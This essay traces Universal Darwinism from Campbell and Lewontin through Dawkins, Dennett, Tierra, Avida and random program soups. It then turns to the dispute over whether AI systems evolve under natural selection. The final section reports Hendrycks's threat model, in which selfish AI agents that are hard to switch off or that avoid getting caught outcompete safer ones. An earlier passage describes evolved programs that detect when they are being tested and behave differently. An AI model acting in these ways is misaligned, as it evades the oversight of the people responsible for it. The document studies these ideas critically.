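# Universal Darwinism and its application to software and AI

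## The conditions for selection, from Campbell to Dawkins, 1960 to 1983

Universal Darwinism is the view that evolution by natural selection does not require genes or living matter. It holds that a population of anything will evolve if its members vary, give rise to others that resemble them, and include some variants that leave more copies than others. Writers have applied the idea to molecules, habits, business firms, scientific theories and computer programs, and since 2023 they have argued over whether it also covers AI systems. That argument depends on how much one can infer about a program or an AI agent just from knowing that it belongs to such a population. Much of the vocabulary dates from between 1960 and 1983, when a psychologist, a geneticist and a zoologist each described selection in terms general enough to apply beyond the animals and plants of Earth.

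Natural selection is the process that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed in 1858 to explain how species change. Members of a species differ, and some of the differences pass from parents to offspring. Some also affect how long an organism lives and how many young it leaves, so the heritable features of the more prolific parents become more common in the next generation. After many generations, organisms come to look as though they were designed for their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares the process to breeding, with Darwin's "struggle for existence" in the breeder's place. Fitness here means the rate at which a variant survives and multiplies, so even a sickly variant has high fitness if it multiplies fast. Heredity means resemblance between parents and offspring, whatever produces it.

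### Blind variation

In "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people and animals gain knowledge by the same kind of process through which species adapt. This process requires a source of variation, a consistent selection process, and a way to keep and reproduce the selected variations. A cat learning to escape from a latched box meets all three requirements. It scratches, bites and pushes until one movement happens to open the latch, and it remembers that movement. Selection has to be consistent because, if a different movement opened the latch every day, remembering the last successful one would not help the cat.

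Campbell chose the word "blind" over "random". Variation is blind when variants are produced without prior knowledge of which one will succeed. The variants need not be equally likely or come in a haphazard order. A radar beam sweeps the sky in a fixed sequence, but the sweep is blind because the sequence doesn't depend on where the aircraft is.

People seldom search blindly. A plumber facing a leak first checks the joint that usually fails. Campbell argued that such shortcuts are themselves products of earlier blind search. Eyesight spares an animal from bumping into walls, but the eye evolved through generations of undirected variation. The plumber's hunch comes from past leaks, the plumber's own or a teacher's. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995) quotes Campbell extending the point to all genuine increases in knowledge. In *The Principle of Blind Variation*, Francis Heylighen agrees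 with Campbell and openly postulates that every search with foresight must have an explanation of this sort. It is a postulate because a follower of Campbell can always attribute the foresight in a critic's example to some earlier search. The claim is therefore about where foresight comes from. It does not settle how much a given search relies on blind trial and how much on stored knowledge, and a program by a skilled engineer may rely almost entirely on stored knowledge.

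The psychologist Liane Gabora has objected that creative thought does not work by selection. Natural selection needs finished alternatives that exist at the same time. Gabora argued that someone developing an idea usually has a single vague one and reshapes it as the problem becomes clearer, so that each thought grows out of the one before. Ideas also keep the changes a thinker makes to them, whereas organisms mostly do not pass on the changes they undergo in life, which is why biologists need selection to explain adaptation.

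Dean Keith Simonton, Campbell's chief defender, replied that blindness comes in degrees. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), he describes an idea by three numbers from 0 to 1: the initial probability $p$ that the thinker comes up with it, its final utility $u$, and the thinker's prior knowledge of that utility, $v$. The idea's sightedness is the product $puv$. A standard repair that a mechanic is certain to think of and knows will work has $p = u = v = 1$, so its sightedness is 1. An unlikely guess that turns out to work, with $p = 0.1$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, has a sightedness of 0.01 and is almost entirely blind. Simonton measures creativity by $(1-p)u(1-v)$, which gives 0.81 for the guess and 0 for the repair.

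This replaces a yes-or-no dispute with a scale, though the inverse relation between creativity and sightedness follows largely from how the two formulas are set up. The scale also answers only part of Gabora's objection, because a single half-formed idea can be more or less blind even when there are no rival ideas to select from.

### Three conditions and a test tube

Ten years after Campbell's paper the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to what he called its "logical skeleton". It consists of three principles, now usually known as Lewontin's conditions:

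1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that the population will undergo evolutionary change while these conditions hold. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so either genes or cultural transmission would do, as long as the correlation is there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later built on this generality when he described selection as an algorithm. Lewontin did not require scarcity either, though competition for limited food can seem essential to natural selection because Darwin came to the idea through Thomas Malthus's essay on overpopulation. Lewontin's counterexample is two bacterial strains growing in more broth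 than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises even though no bacterium has taken anything from another.

His clearest case of selection outside living organisms came from the laboratory of the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who with his colleagues mixed the four chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme occasionally makes mistakes, which produce mutants, and some mutants replicate faster than the original under particular conditions. One replicated faster when any of the four building blocks was in short supply. Another resisted a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis. With the inhibitor present, the original RNA (the "wild type") doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes.

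Suppose that a tube starts with equal numbers of the two and that neither runs out of materials. After $t$ minutes the ratio of mutant to wild type is

$$\frac{2^{t/2.0}}{2^{t/4.1}} = 2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{2.0}-\frac{1}{4.1}\right)}$$

In an hour the mutant doubles 30 times and the wild type about 14.6 times, so the mutant becomes roughly $2^{15.4}$, or about 42,000, times as common. Without the inhibitor, both types double every 1.0 minute, so their ratio stays at one to one and there is no selection between them.

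The inhibitor also halved the mutant's speed, but the mutant took over because the inhibitor slowed the wild type more. Someone who knew only that the tube held molecules that vary and copy themselves could have said that selection might occur, but would have needed to know which chemical was in the tube to predict that resistance would spread.

Fast multiplication can also do harm. Lewontin describes a mutant of the bread mould *Neurospora*, called "poky", in which abnormal mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell with energy) displace the normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. In another fungus, *Aspergillus*, selection runs in opposite directions at two levels. A mutant particle inside the cell multiplies faster than the normal one, but a fungus that carries only the mutant dies, and the two pressures keep the mixture in balance. An observer who watched only the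 particles, or only the whole organisms, would make the wrong forecast. The conditions for selection apply to both populations, but we can't predict from them which population will decide the outcome.

Lewontin thought that the principles applied to everything from prebiotic molecules to ecosystems. But he complained that biologists had an excess of theory about selection above and below the level of the individual organism, and almost no direct experimental or field evidence for it. They had found it much easier to show that a population could in principle meet the conditions than to show that selection explained anything about it.

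### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

Even the claim that such a population will evolve is too strong. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) examined the standard short summaries, including Lewontin's, and found exceptions to each. The 1970 version requires fitness to be heritable, which isn't necessary for evolution. If tall parents have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects fitness.

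Lewontin's 1980 version avoids this problem by requiring that the trait be heritable and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. But counting offspring ignores time. Although one of Lewontin's two bacterial strains divides faster than the other, every bacterium in both strains divides into two, so the strains are equally fit when measured by offspring per individual. The 1970 version can cover this case because it uses the word "rate".

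A more instructive failure is a population of six asexual individuals, three short (height 1) and three tall (height 2):

| Parents | Height | Offspring each | Mean height of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tall | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One tall | 2 | 7 | 1.57 |

Height varies, and tall parents have three offspring on average while short parents have one. Height is also heritable. The usual measure of heritability, the slope of the line that best predicts offspring height from parental height, is 0.86, where 1 would mean that a difference between parents reappears in full among their offspring. The population meets every condition in the 1980 summary, and those conditions favour height. But the prolific tall parent has four tall offspring and three short ones. In total, the new generation has six tall members and six short ones, so mean height stays at 1.5.

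An equation by the population geneticist George Price shows where the expected increase went. It splits the change in the mean of a trait $Z$ into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{Z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, Z) + \mathrm{E}_w(\Delta Z)$$

The covariance term measures how strongly the trait varies with relative fitness $w$, which is each parent's number of offspring divided by the average number. In this population it is +0.25. The other term is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. Only the prolific parent's offspring differ from their parent, and they contribute −0.25, so the two terms sum to zero.

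Godfrey-Smith concludes that the summary is an approximation. It treats heritability as a property of the whole parental generation, so parents who contribute little to the next generation still affect the prediction for that generation. He considers it reasonable to correct this by giving parents with more offspring more weight when measuring heritability. Here that lowers the slope only from 0.86 to 0.67, so height still counts as heritable and the mean still does not change. The correction also means that an observer could no longer measure heredity and fitness separately. He admits that his six individuals are a toy example, though the fittest parents in a real population could also transmit a trait differently from the rest. The mean in a real population can also stay the same for a more ordinary reason. If the fittest individuals are of medium height because they carry two different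 versions of a gene, their offspring will include tall and short individuals again in every generation.

Verifying variation, fitness differences and heredity therefore gives good grounds to expect change but does not guarantee it. Godfrey-Smith also widens the range of cases in two ways. First, he does not require variation to be random. Selection can act on directed variation, meaning variants produced with some knowledge of what is likely to work, though he notes that selection may then explain less of the outcome. Second, he sees no theoretical importance, within biology, in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, because preference and choice play a causal part in many cases that biologists call natural. A dog breeder's kennel and a wolf pack can both meet the conditions, although the presence of a breeder still matters for predicting how the animals will change.

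### Adaptive complexity on other planets

The zoologist Richard Dawkins gave the view its name in his 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism". Lewontin had reasoned from conditions to the change they produce, but Dawkins started with adaptive complexity, a feature of living things, and reasoned back to the process that must have produced it. An eye, for example, has many interlocking parts, each suited to seeing and to the other parts, and the combination is far too improbable to have arisen in one stroke of luck. Dawkins argued that only Darwinian selection is "in principle capable of doing the job", as quoted in the Cambridge Philosophical Society's *Universal Darwinism*.

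Dawkins sets out this argument by elimination again, at length, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He calls it an armchair approach. Other authors had weighed the evidence for and against Darwinism's rivals, while he asks whether those rivals could explain adaptive complexity even if they were true. A single lucky accident might produce two or three well-fitted features of an eye, but not all of them. Random change in populations without selection certainly happens, and Dawkins accepts that it probably accounts for most evolution at the molecular level, but it has no tendency to make anything work better. Selection also draws on chance, in the form of mutation, but it keeps the improvements, so each new mutation starts from those already accumulated. Adaptations too improbable to arise in a single accident can therefore arise through many steps, each only modestly improbable.

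The rival theory that gets the most attention is associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck. As Dawkins reconstructs it, organs that an animal uses grow, organs that it neglects shrink, and offspring inherit these changes. On this theory, people who walk barefoot get tougher soles, their children are born with slightly tougher soles than their parents were, and the improvement builds up over generations. Experiments have given no good support for the claim that such changes are inherited. Even if they were, it is hard to see how use could build a lens. Use can enlarge a muscle or thicken skin, but light passing through a lens does not make the lens any clearer.

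In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) illustrate a deeper difficulty with an imaginary planet where Lamarck was right. Most of what happens to a body during its life damages it. If giraffes there passed on every acquired characteristic, their calves would inherit rheumatism and failing eyesight along with long necks. Improvement requires a filter that passes on useful changes and blocks injuries, and the only available explanation for such a filter is that natural selection produced it. Natural selection must also explain why bodies respond usefully to use. Muscles could just as well waste away with exercise, and if they reliably grow, that is because ancestors whose muscles grew with exercise did better. Hodgson and Knudsen quote Dawkins as saying that a Lamarckian process can explain adaptive improvement only by "riding on the back of the Darwinian theory".

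Hodgson and Knudsen also see a practical obstacle. To pass on a longer neck, a giraffe's body would need a way to identify which genes to alter, and by how much, without disrupting those genes' other functions. Genes do not correspond one to one with parts of the body, so nothing in the neck indicates which changes to make. They compare the task to an expert redesigning computer software, and think it very unlikely to happen in nature without a designer.

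The objection about the filter, like Campbell's claim about shortcuts, applies only to the origin of adaptation. It shows that the inheritance of acquired improvements cannot be the original source of adaptation, but not that such inheritance is impossible or ineffective once a filter exists. Hodgson and Knudsen say that Darwinism and Lamarckism do not exclude each other. Neither obstacle necessarily applies where a designer supplies the filter and can edit the inherited instructions directly, as with AI agents that pass improvements on to their successors.

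Dawkins's Darwinism is universal because his reasoning does not rely on DNA or anything else peculiar to Earth. He predicts that any life elsewhere in the universe, however strange, will have evolved by some kind of Darwinian selection. Dawkins (2015) repeats this conjecture in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* in terms of the replicator, a word he had made familiar in the 1970s. A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how many copies there will be. Genes are the standard example. He calls an organism a vehicle because it is not copied itself but works to copy the genes it carries. He writes that any replicator that comes into existence could "potentially" be the basis for Darwinian selection.

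Selection may not require replicators. Godfrey-Smith objects that the concept implies some fixed standard of faithful copying, whereas evolution requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parental generation. Lewontin had already described a possible case of selection without copying machinery, from the Russian biochemist Alexander Oparin's account of the origin of life. In that account, droplets of large molecules absorb material from their surroundings, grow and divide. Their composition affects how fast they grow and how soon they break up, so some compositions spread at the expense of others.

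In the book, Dawkins claims that selection is the only *known* theory that can explain adaptation, so his argument by elimination cannot rule out an unknown one. Almost forty years after the essay, whether selection is the only explanation for adaptation was still an open question, according to the Cambridge Philosophical Society. Its speaker examined cases from biology, culture and machine learning and defended a weaker position, that adaptation always required some interplay of variation and selection at some point in the history of the adapted system. This position allows for a long period of deliberate design between that interplay and the finished system.

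Dawkins's inference also goes only from adaptive complexity to a history of selection. He could not infer adaptive complexity from selection, because selection can occur without producing it. In Spiegelman's tube, for example, the winning molecule was the one that the inhibitor slowed least.

In the first chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins classes computers and cars as biological objects because they owe their complexity to the living things that designed them. Anyone who found a computer on a distant planet could conclude that life existed there or once had. The selection that explains the computer's complexity acted on the ancestors of its engineers. Dawkins's prediction in "Universal Darwinism" was about life on other planets, and he did not offer it as an account of how software changes.

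## Dennett's algorithm and evolving computer programs, 1990 to 2024

Dawkins had argued that selection must explain complex life wherever it exists. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) offered a reason why the same process could run in many different materials. He described natural selection as an algorithm, a formal procedure that reliably yields a certain sort of result whenever something carries it out. By then the ecologist Thomas Ray had watched self-copying programs evolve in a computer's memory. Later experimenters rewarded such programs for solving problems, or waited for them to arise from random code.

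### Selection as an algorithm

Dennett picks out three features of algorithms:

1. Substrate neutrality: the procedure works because of its logical structure, so any material will do if it permits the exact steps.
2. Underlying mindlessness: each step is simple enough for a "dutiful idiot" or a machine to perform.
3. Guaranteed results: the procedure always does whatever it does, provided that nothing goes wrong in carrying it out.

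Long division has all three properties. A pupil dividing 326,574 by 47 can start by guessing how many times 47 goes into 326. If she tries 7, she gets 329, which is too large, so she tries 6. A worse guess takes her longer to correct but doesn't change the answer. She needs no insight at any step, and she could work in pencil or in skywriting. Her guesses also show that an algorithm can use chance, as natural selection does with mutation.

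Dennett's other example is a knockout tournament. If 1,024 people enter, ten rounds are certain to produce one winner, but what the winner is good at depends on the contest. In a coin-tossing tournament, someone is sure to win ten tosses in a row, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to win an eleventh. In a tennis tournament, the winner is probably a good player. An entrant with a 90% chance of beating any opponent has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of winning the tournament, compared with about 0.1% for each entrant in the coin-tossing. If the game changed from tennis to chess to golf between rounds, the winner need not be especially good at any of them.

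Dennett compares natural selection to the tennis tournament. He is interested in the results it is guaranteed to tend to produce, which depend on what the contest rewards and on whether the contest stays the same.

Dennett therefore denies that evolution is an algorithm for producing human beings. A coin-tossing tournament has to produce a winner, but the winner would be foolish to conclude that it had to be him. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued that if the tape of life were played again from an early point, humans would almost certainly not appear. Dennett agrees, at least about hairless, upright primates with five fingers on each hand, yet he spends two chapters attacking Gould as an opponent of the algorithmic view. In *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was unconvinced, and saw no conflict between a mindless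 process and one whose results depend heavily on accident. She added that Darwin's theory in its current form could not predict under what conditions complexity will increase, or how long the increase will take.

Another reviewer, the geneticist H. Allen Orr, objected that the material does matter. If the hereditary contributions of two parents blended like paint, evolution would soon stop. When parents pair at random and each child is the average of the two, the variance of a trait halves in every generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of it is left for selection to act on. Genes avoid this because the mother's and the father's stay distinct in the child. Dennett (1996), in *One Fan's Pratfalls*, replied that the trouble with blending is "the code, not the substrate". Gregor Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance without knowing what genes were made of, and evolving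 software that averaged its parents would fail in the same way. The reply succeeds, but it also shows that substrate neutrality covers only materials that carry out the required steps, and whether a given material does so has to be established separately.

### Can openers and sorted lists

Some critics, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, complained that Dennett's definition makes every natural process an algorithm, making his claim about evolution trivial. Dennett had raised this problem himself in the book, where he asks whether surf pounding on a beach is an algorithmic process. He answers that one can treat any process as an algorithm, and that this is worth doing where it explains something. For example, waves sort grains of sand, which explains why the grains on a beach are so uniform in size.

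Miłkowski (2009), in *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, objects more specifically that Dennett's three features do not separate processes that are themselves computations from processes that a computer can simulate. Opening a can has all three features. It is substrate neutral, since a hand-operated or motor-driven opener will do, it takes no intelligence, and it reliably produces an open can. But a can opener doesn't compute anything, and we can explain how it works without supposing that it processes information about the can. A computation needs, among other things, an output causally connected to any input, and a description as code that explains more than the physics does.

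Miłkowski then tries to write the code for natural selection. Engineers who use evolutionary algorithms, for instance to design aircraft wings, write a function that scores each candidate, but nature has no such function. If he replaces the scoring function with an instruction to select naturally in the environment, the program only restates the theory.

This is a stronger objection to the word "algorithm" than to Dennett's use of it, because Miłkowski accepts that natural selection could occur in many materials. He also holds that evolutionary algorithms produce only descriptions of evolution, not adapted populations. That is a fair description of a computer model of bacteria facing an antibiotic, but less fair for a program that copies itself in a computer's memory, where the copies exist and displace other programs. His remark about the scoring function applies to these programs too, since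 an experimenter may have written a scoring function for them.

The computer scientist Richard Watson accepts that natural selection occurs in living populations and produces adaptations. But in *Is Evolution by Natural Selection the Algorithm of Biological Evolution?* (2012), he doubts that the textbook version, a population meeting Lewontin's conditions, is enough to produce the adaptation we see in nature. He draws an analogy with sorting a list of numbers. Many sorting programs repeat a single operation that compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Bubblesort applies it to neighbours in repeated passes through the list, and needs $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ numbers. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons. For 1,000 numbers, bubblesort needs 499,500 comparisons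 and mergesort roughly 10,000. Someone who knew only that a program contained the compare-and-swap operation could not tell whether it was bubblesort or mergesort, or even whether it sorted correctly.

Watson thinks biologists may be in a similar position. Organisms evolve habits that change whom they live among and compete with, so the results of selection alter how selection works later. Cells that once multiplied alone came to multiply only as parts of larger bodies, which changed the units being selected.

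Dennett's account allows for this, since he wrote that Darwin discovered a large class of related algorithms, not just one. In *Evolution as Algorithm*, Dennett (1995) uses "crane" for a product of natural selection that speeds up further selection, and Watson's examples could count as cranes. Watson has some sympathy with the view that plain selection builds such structures by itself, but he points out that it will not do so in every material. If he is right, two populations could both meet Lewontin's conditions yet differ greatly in what they can ever produce. He concedes that his case rests on an analogy and that the relevant facts about biological evolution are not known.

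Dennett had suggested that computer simulations could test Gould's claim, because an experimenter can rewind them and run them again. Mitchell, who worked in the field, thought the simulations were still too primitive to settle it.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray wanted programs to evolve without a target. In the experiments he criticised, the programmer decided in advance what would count as fit, so the organisms were, in his words, "not free to invent their own fitness functions". In Tierra, the system he described in 1991, programs competed for processor time, which stood in for energy, and for space in memory. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions that could copy itself, then let it multiply and mutate without scoring its descendants.

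Parasites were among the first things to evolve. Ray (1996), in *Parasites*, describes programs that had lost almost half of their code and ran the corresponding code in neighbouring programs instead. This was possible because a Tierran program finds the code it needs by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and the match may lie inside another program. The parasites multiplied almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much code to copy.

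Hosts that were immune to parasites evolved as well, along with "hyper-parasites" that took energy from others. The smallest program had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger* in 1992. The largest had more than 23,000. Ray told the *Messenger* he had "no idea" Tierra would produce all these types.

Tierra showed that natural selection works on code even when nobody has set a goal, but Ray still chose the rules. Each instruction took time to copy, which gave short programs an advantage, and one program could run another's code. Without the second rule, parasites of this kind could not have arisen, although the programs would still have met Lewontin's conditions.

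### Rewards in Avida

Avida, a later platform for evolving programs, also starts from a self-copying ancestor but lets the experimenter reward particular abilities with extra processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complex ability can evolve by small steps. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Copying required 15 of these, and the other 35 did nothing. On average, one in 400 copied instructions mutated into another of the 26 available. Copying errors also sometimes inserted or deleted an instruction.

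The most complex of the rewarded abilities was a logic function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree. The programs' only logic instruction was *nand*, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five *nand* operations. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions, multiplying a program's processor time by $2^n$ for each one it performed, where $n$ is the smallest number of *nand* operations the function needs. The factor was 2 for the simplest functions and 32 for EQU. A program that performed all nine would get $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times the processor time of a program of the same length that performed none.

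They also ran populations in which some or all of the simpler functions earned nothing:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers every case in which one or two of the simpler rewards were removed. EQU evolved at least once in each case, so no single simpler function was necessary. When all of the simpler rewards were removed, however, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could be built.

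Selection still acted on the populations in the last row. Their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster, and an average of 21.5 million different genotypes appeared in these populations, against 12.2 million in those rewarded for all nine functions. Lewontin's conditions held in both environments. Because the rewards differed, the populations rewarded for all nine functions often evolved a complex ability, while those in the last row only became better at copying themselves.

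Lenski and colleagues expected readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a convincing defence of Darwin's account of complex organs, but it doesn't show that a new environment will supply the steps, because the experimenters supplied them in Avida.

The path to EQU was hard to foresee even with the rewards in place. In the population the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The mutation just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Across the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the number of steps ranged from 51 to 721. The repeated runs are a small-scale version of Gould's thought experiment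 about replaying the tape of life, and almost half of them evolved EQU by very different routes.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that could copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. They used an extension of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in which ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions and two of those copy a byte. The computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single program, and cuts it in half again. Nothing scores the programs, and none are added or removed. Because instructions and data share the same space, a program can overwrite itself or its partner. If it writes itself over its partner, there are then two copies of it.

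At the start there was variation but no reliable heredity, so natural selection could have little effect. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by measuring how well the whole collection compressed, since many copies of one program compress to far less space than random bytes do. Takeovers happened about as often without background mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 shorter runs, each lasting 128 rounds, had a takeover, so few of the self-copiers can have been present from the beginning. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

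Two of the same researchers later revised this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test that could recognise a single self-copying program before it spread, so they could compare interaction with plain random sampling:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
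| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with a byte that helps align the copy | 94,000 |

Random sampling from a suitable mix of bytes thus found a self-copier after testing about a fiftieth as many programs as interaction did. It still needed fewer programs than interaction when the researchers changed only one byte in 200 at each step instead of drawing whole new programs. This fits an older result described in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). The computer scientist John Koza had noticed that random search could find self-replicating programs in the language Lisp. But the takeover requires interaction, because a program has to overwrite others to spread.

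How easily self-copiers arise depends heavily on the language's instructions. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw any arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes long. None arose in a variant that allowed a 25-byte self-copier either. When they put a hand-written self-copier into SUBLEQ or the variant, it often took over, so both languages could sustain copying once it existed.

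Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, combined a random start with tasks like Avida's. They divided 524,288 random programs, written in the machine code of the Z80 microprocessor, into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. Programs that gave correct answers got more chances to interact, but they still had to copy themselves. The first self-copiers used all 32 bytes of a program for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. It rose again when more compact self-copiers replaced them and left room for calculation. As in Avida, solving easier tasks helped programs solve harder ones. When the whole population worked on a single task, in separate runs for each of the 32, it solved at most 15 of them. Connected groups working on different tasks did much better. Populations solved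 more of the hard tasks when the researchers built exact copying into the system than when copying had to evolve.

The researchers also penalised programs for taking many steps during the test. One of the processor's registers, a small store for a single number, held the input to the polynomial during a test and always held zero when two programs interacted. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check this register and stop early only if the number was not zero. This let them take fewer steps during the test and still copy themselves outside it.

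## The dispute over whether AI models are under natural selection, 2023 to 2026

The programs in Tierra and Avida evolved in worlds that researchers had built to study evolution. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the AI industry's products will also evolve by natural selection, even though nobody built the industry for that purpose. He also argued that the most successful of these products will probably act against human interests. His main critics grant that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but dispute what follows from that.

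### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, which may leave natural selection as a dominant force in AI development.
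4. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably behave selfishly.

AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals all want systems adapted to their own needs. Developers ensure heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, when they modify an existing model or train a new one from scratch with a proven architecture and familiar data. Being useful raises a system's fitness, but so does only appearing useful or being hard to switch off. A company is more likely to keep a system that runs so much of its daily business that stopping it would be costly than one it can easily stop.

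The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. Hendrycks's examples include musical genres, legal systems and car designs, and he doesn't claim that all of these endanger people. AI agents worry him because they can act on the world themselves and might one day outcompete humans at everything.

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that helps something propagate its own information, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require bad intentions. The lancet liver fluke, for example, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. Hendrycks also counts an AI system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, or if it is so charming that its users would protest at losing it. With a definition this broad, selection unsurprisingly favours selfishness, since anything that spreads must have features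 that help it spread. The danger depends on whether those features also harm people. Hendrycks notes that selfishness doesn't always involve seeking power or even self-preservation, because an organism can spread its information by dying for its relatives.

Hendrycks argues that the harm would come from competition. He imagines one company telling its AI agents never to break the law, and another telling its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to do better, and rivals will copy them. He also sees a historical trend in this direction, from Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules that engineers could inspect, to later systems that learned for themselves in ways that even their developers do not fully understand.

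In an appendix, Hendrycks answers the obvious objection that people choose which AI systems to build and copy, as breeders choose which dogs to mate. He argues that developers have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. He concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", and cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology.

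### Darwinian spaces and domesticated AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), think that this is where the argument goes wrong. They begin with a later idea of Godfrey-Smith's, "Darwinian spaces", which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Each evolving population has a position along several dimensions, such as how faithfully its members are copied and how far their success depends on their own features and not on luck. Populations near one corner are textbook cases of natural selection. Others, such as human empires that grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, are marginal. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from the textbook cases in several ways:

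| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional random errors | Unclear whether variants will come from copying errors or from designers |
| Borrowing between lineages | Little; traits come from parents | Extensive, especially where developers publish their models |
| Size of change | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
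| Intelligent direction | None | Designers foresee some effects of a change and choose what to release |

A process that is less Darwinian in this sense is not necessarily slower or safer. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages borrow freely from one another. But bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from other lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a similar worry about AI systems that find and incorporate the code they need. Design can also produce useful changes much faster than random mutation. Harris's (2026) mathematical model replaces random mutation with descendants that AI systems design.

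Boudry and Friederich put most weight on intelligent direction, especially on who does the selecting. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, house cats are only half domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Domestication is a form of breeder-controlled selection, in which people decide what is copied, while in uncontrolled selection no one decides.

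Their main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also satisfies, to show that AI systems are under natural selection, but he relies on what happens in the wild, where selection is blind, to show that they will become selfish. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from mating, but they have also made fighting dogs vicious. Variation, differential fitness and heredity are present in both cases, so we can't predict which kind of dog to expect without knowing what the breeder wants.

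This is a good objection to any direct inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI, but Hendrycks also argues that competition limits what the breeder can choose. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, with the help of regulation.

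The comparison with airliners works best for failures that customers and regulators can see, such as crashes. An AI system that tells users what they want to hear may look better to them than one that tells them the truth, and Hendrycks points out that people who train AI by rewarding correct answers are rewarding the answers they believe to be correct. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is more opaque than an airliner and has many more uses to regulate, but they reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding heredity. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, they argue, but their ignorance didn't turn breeding into blind selection for selfishness.

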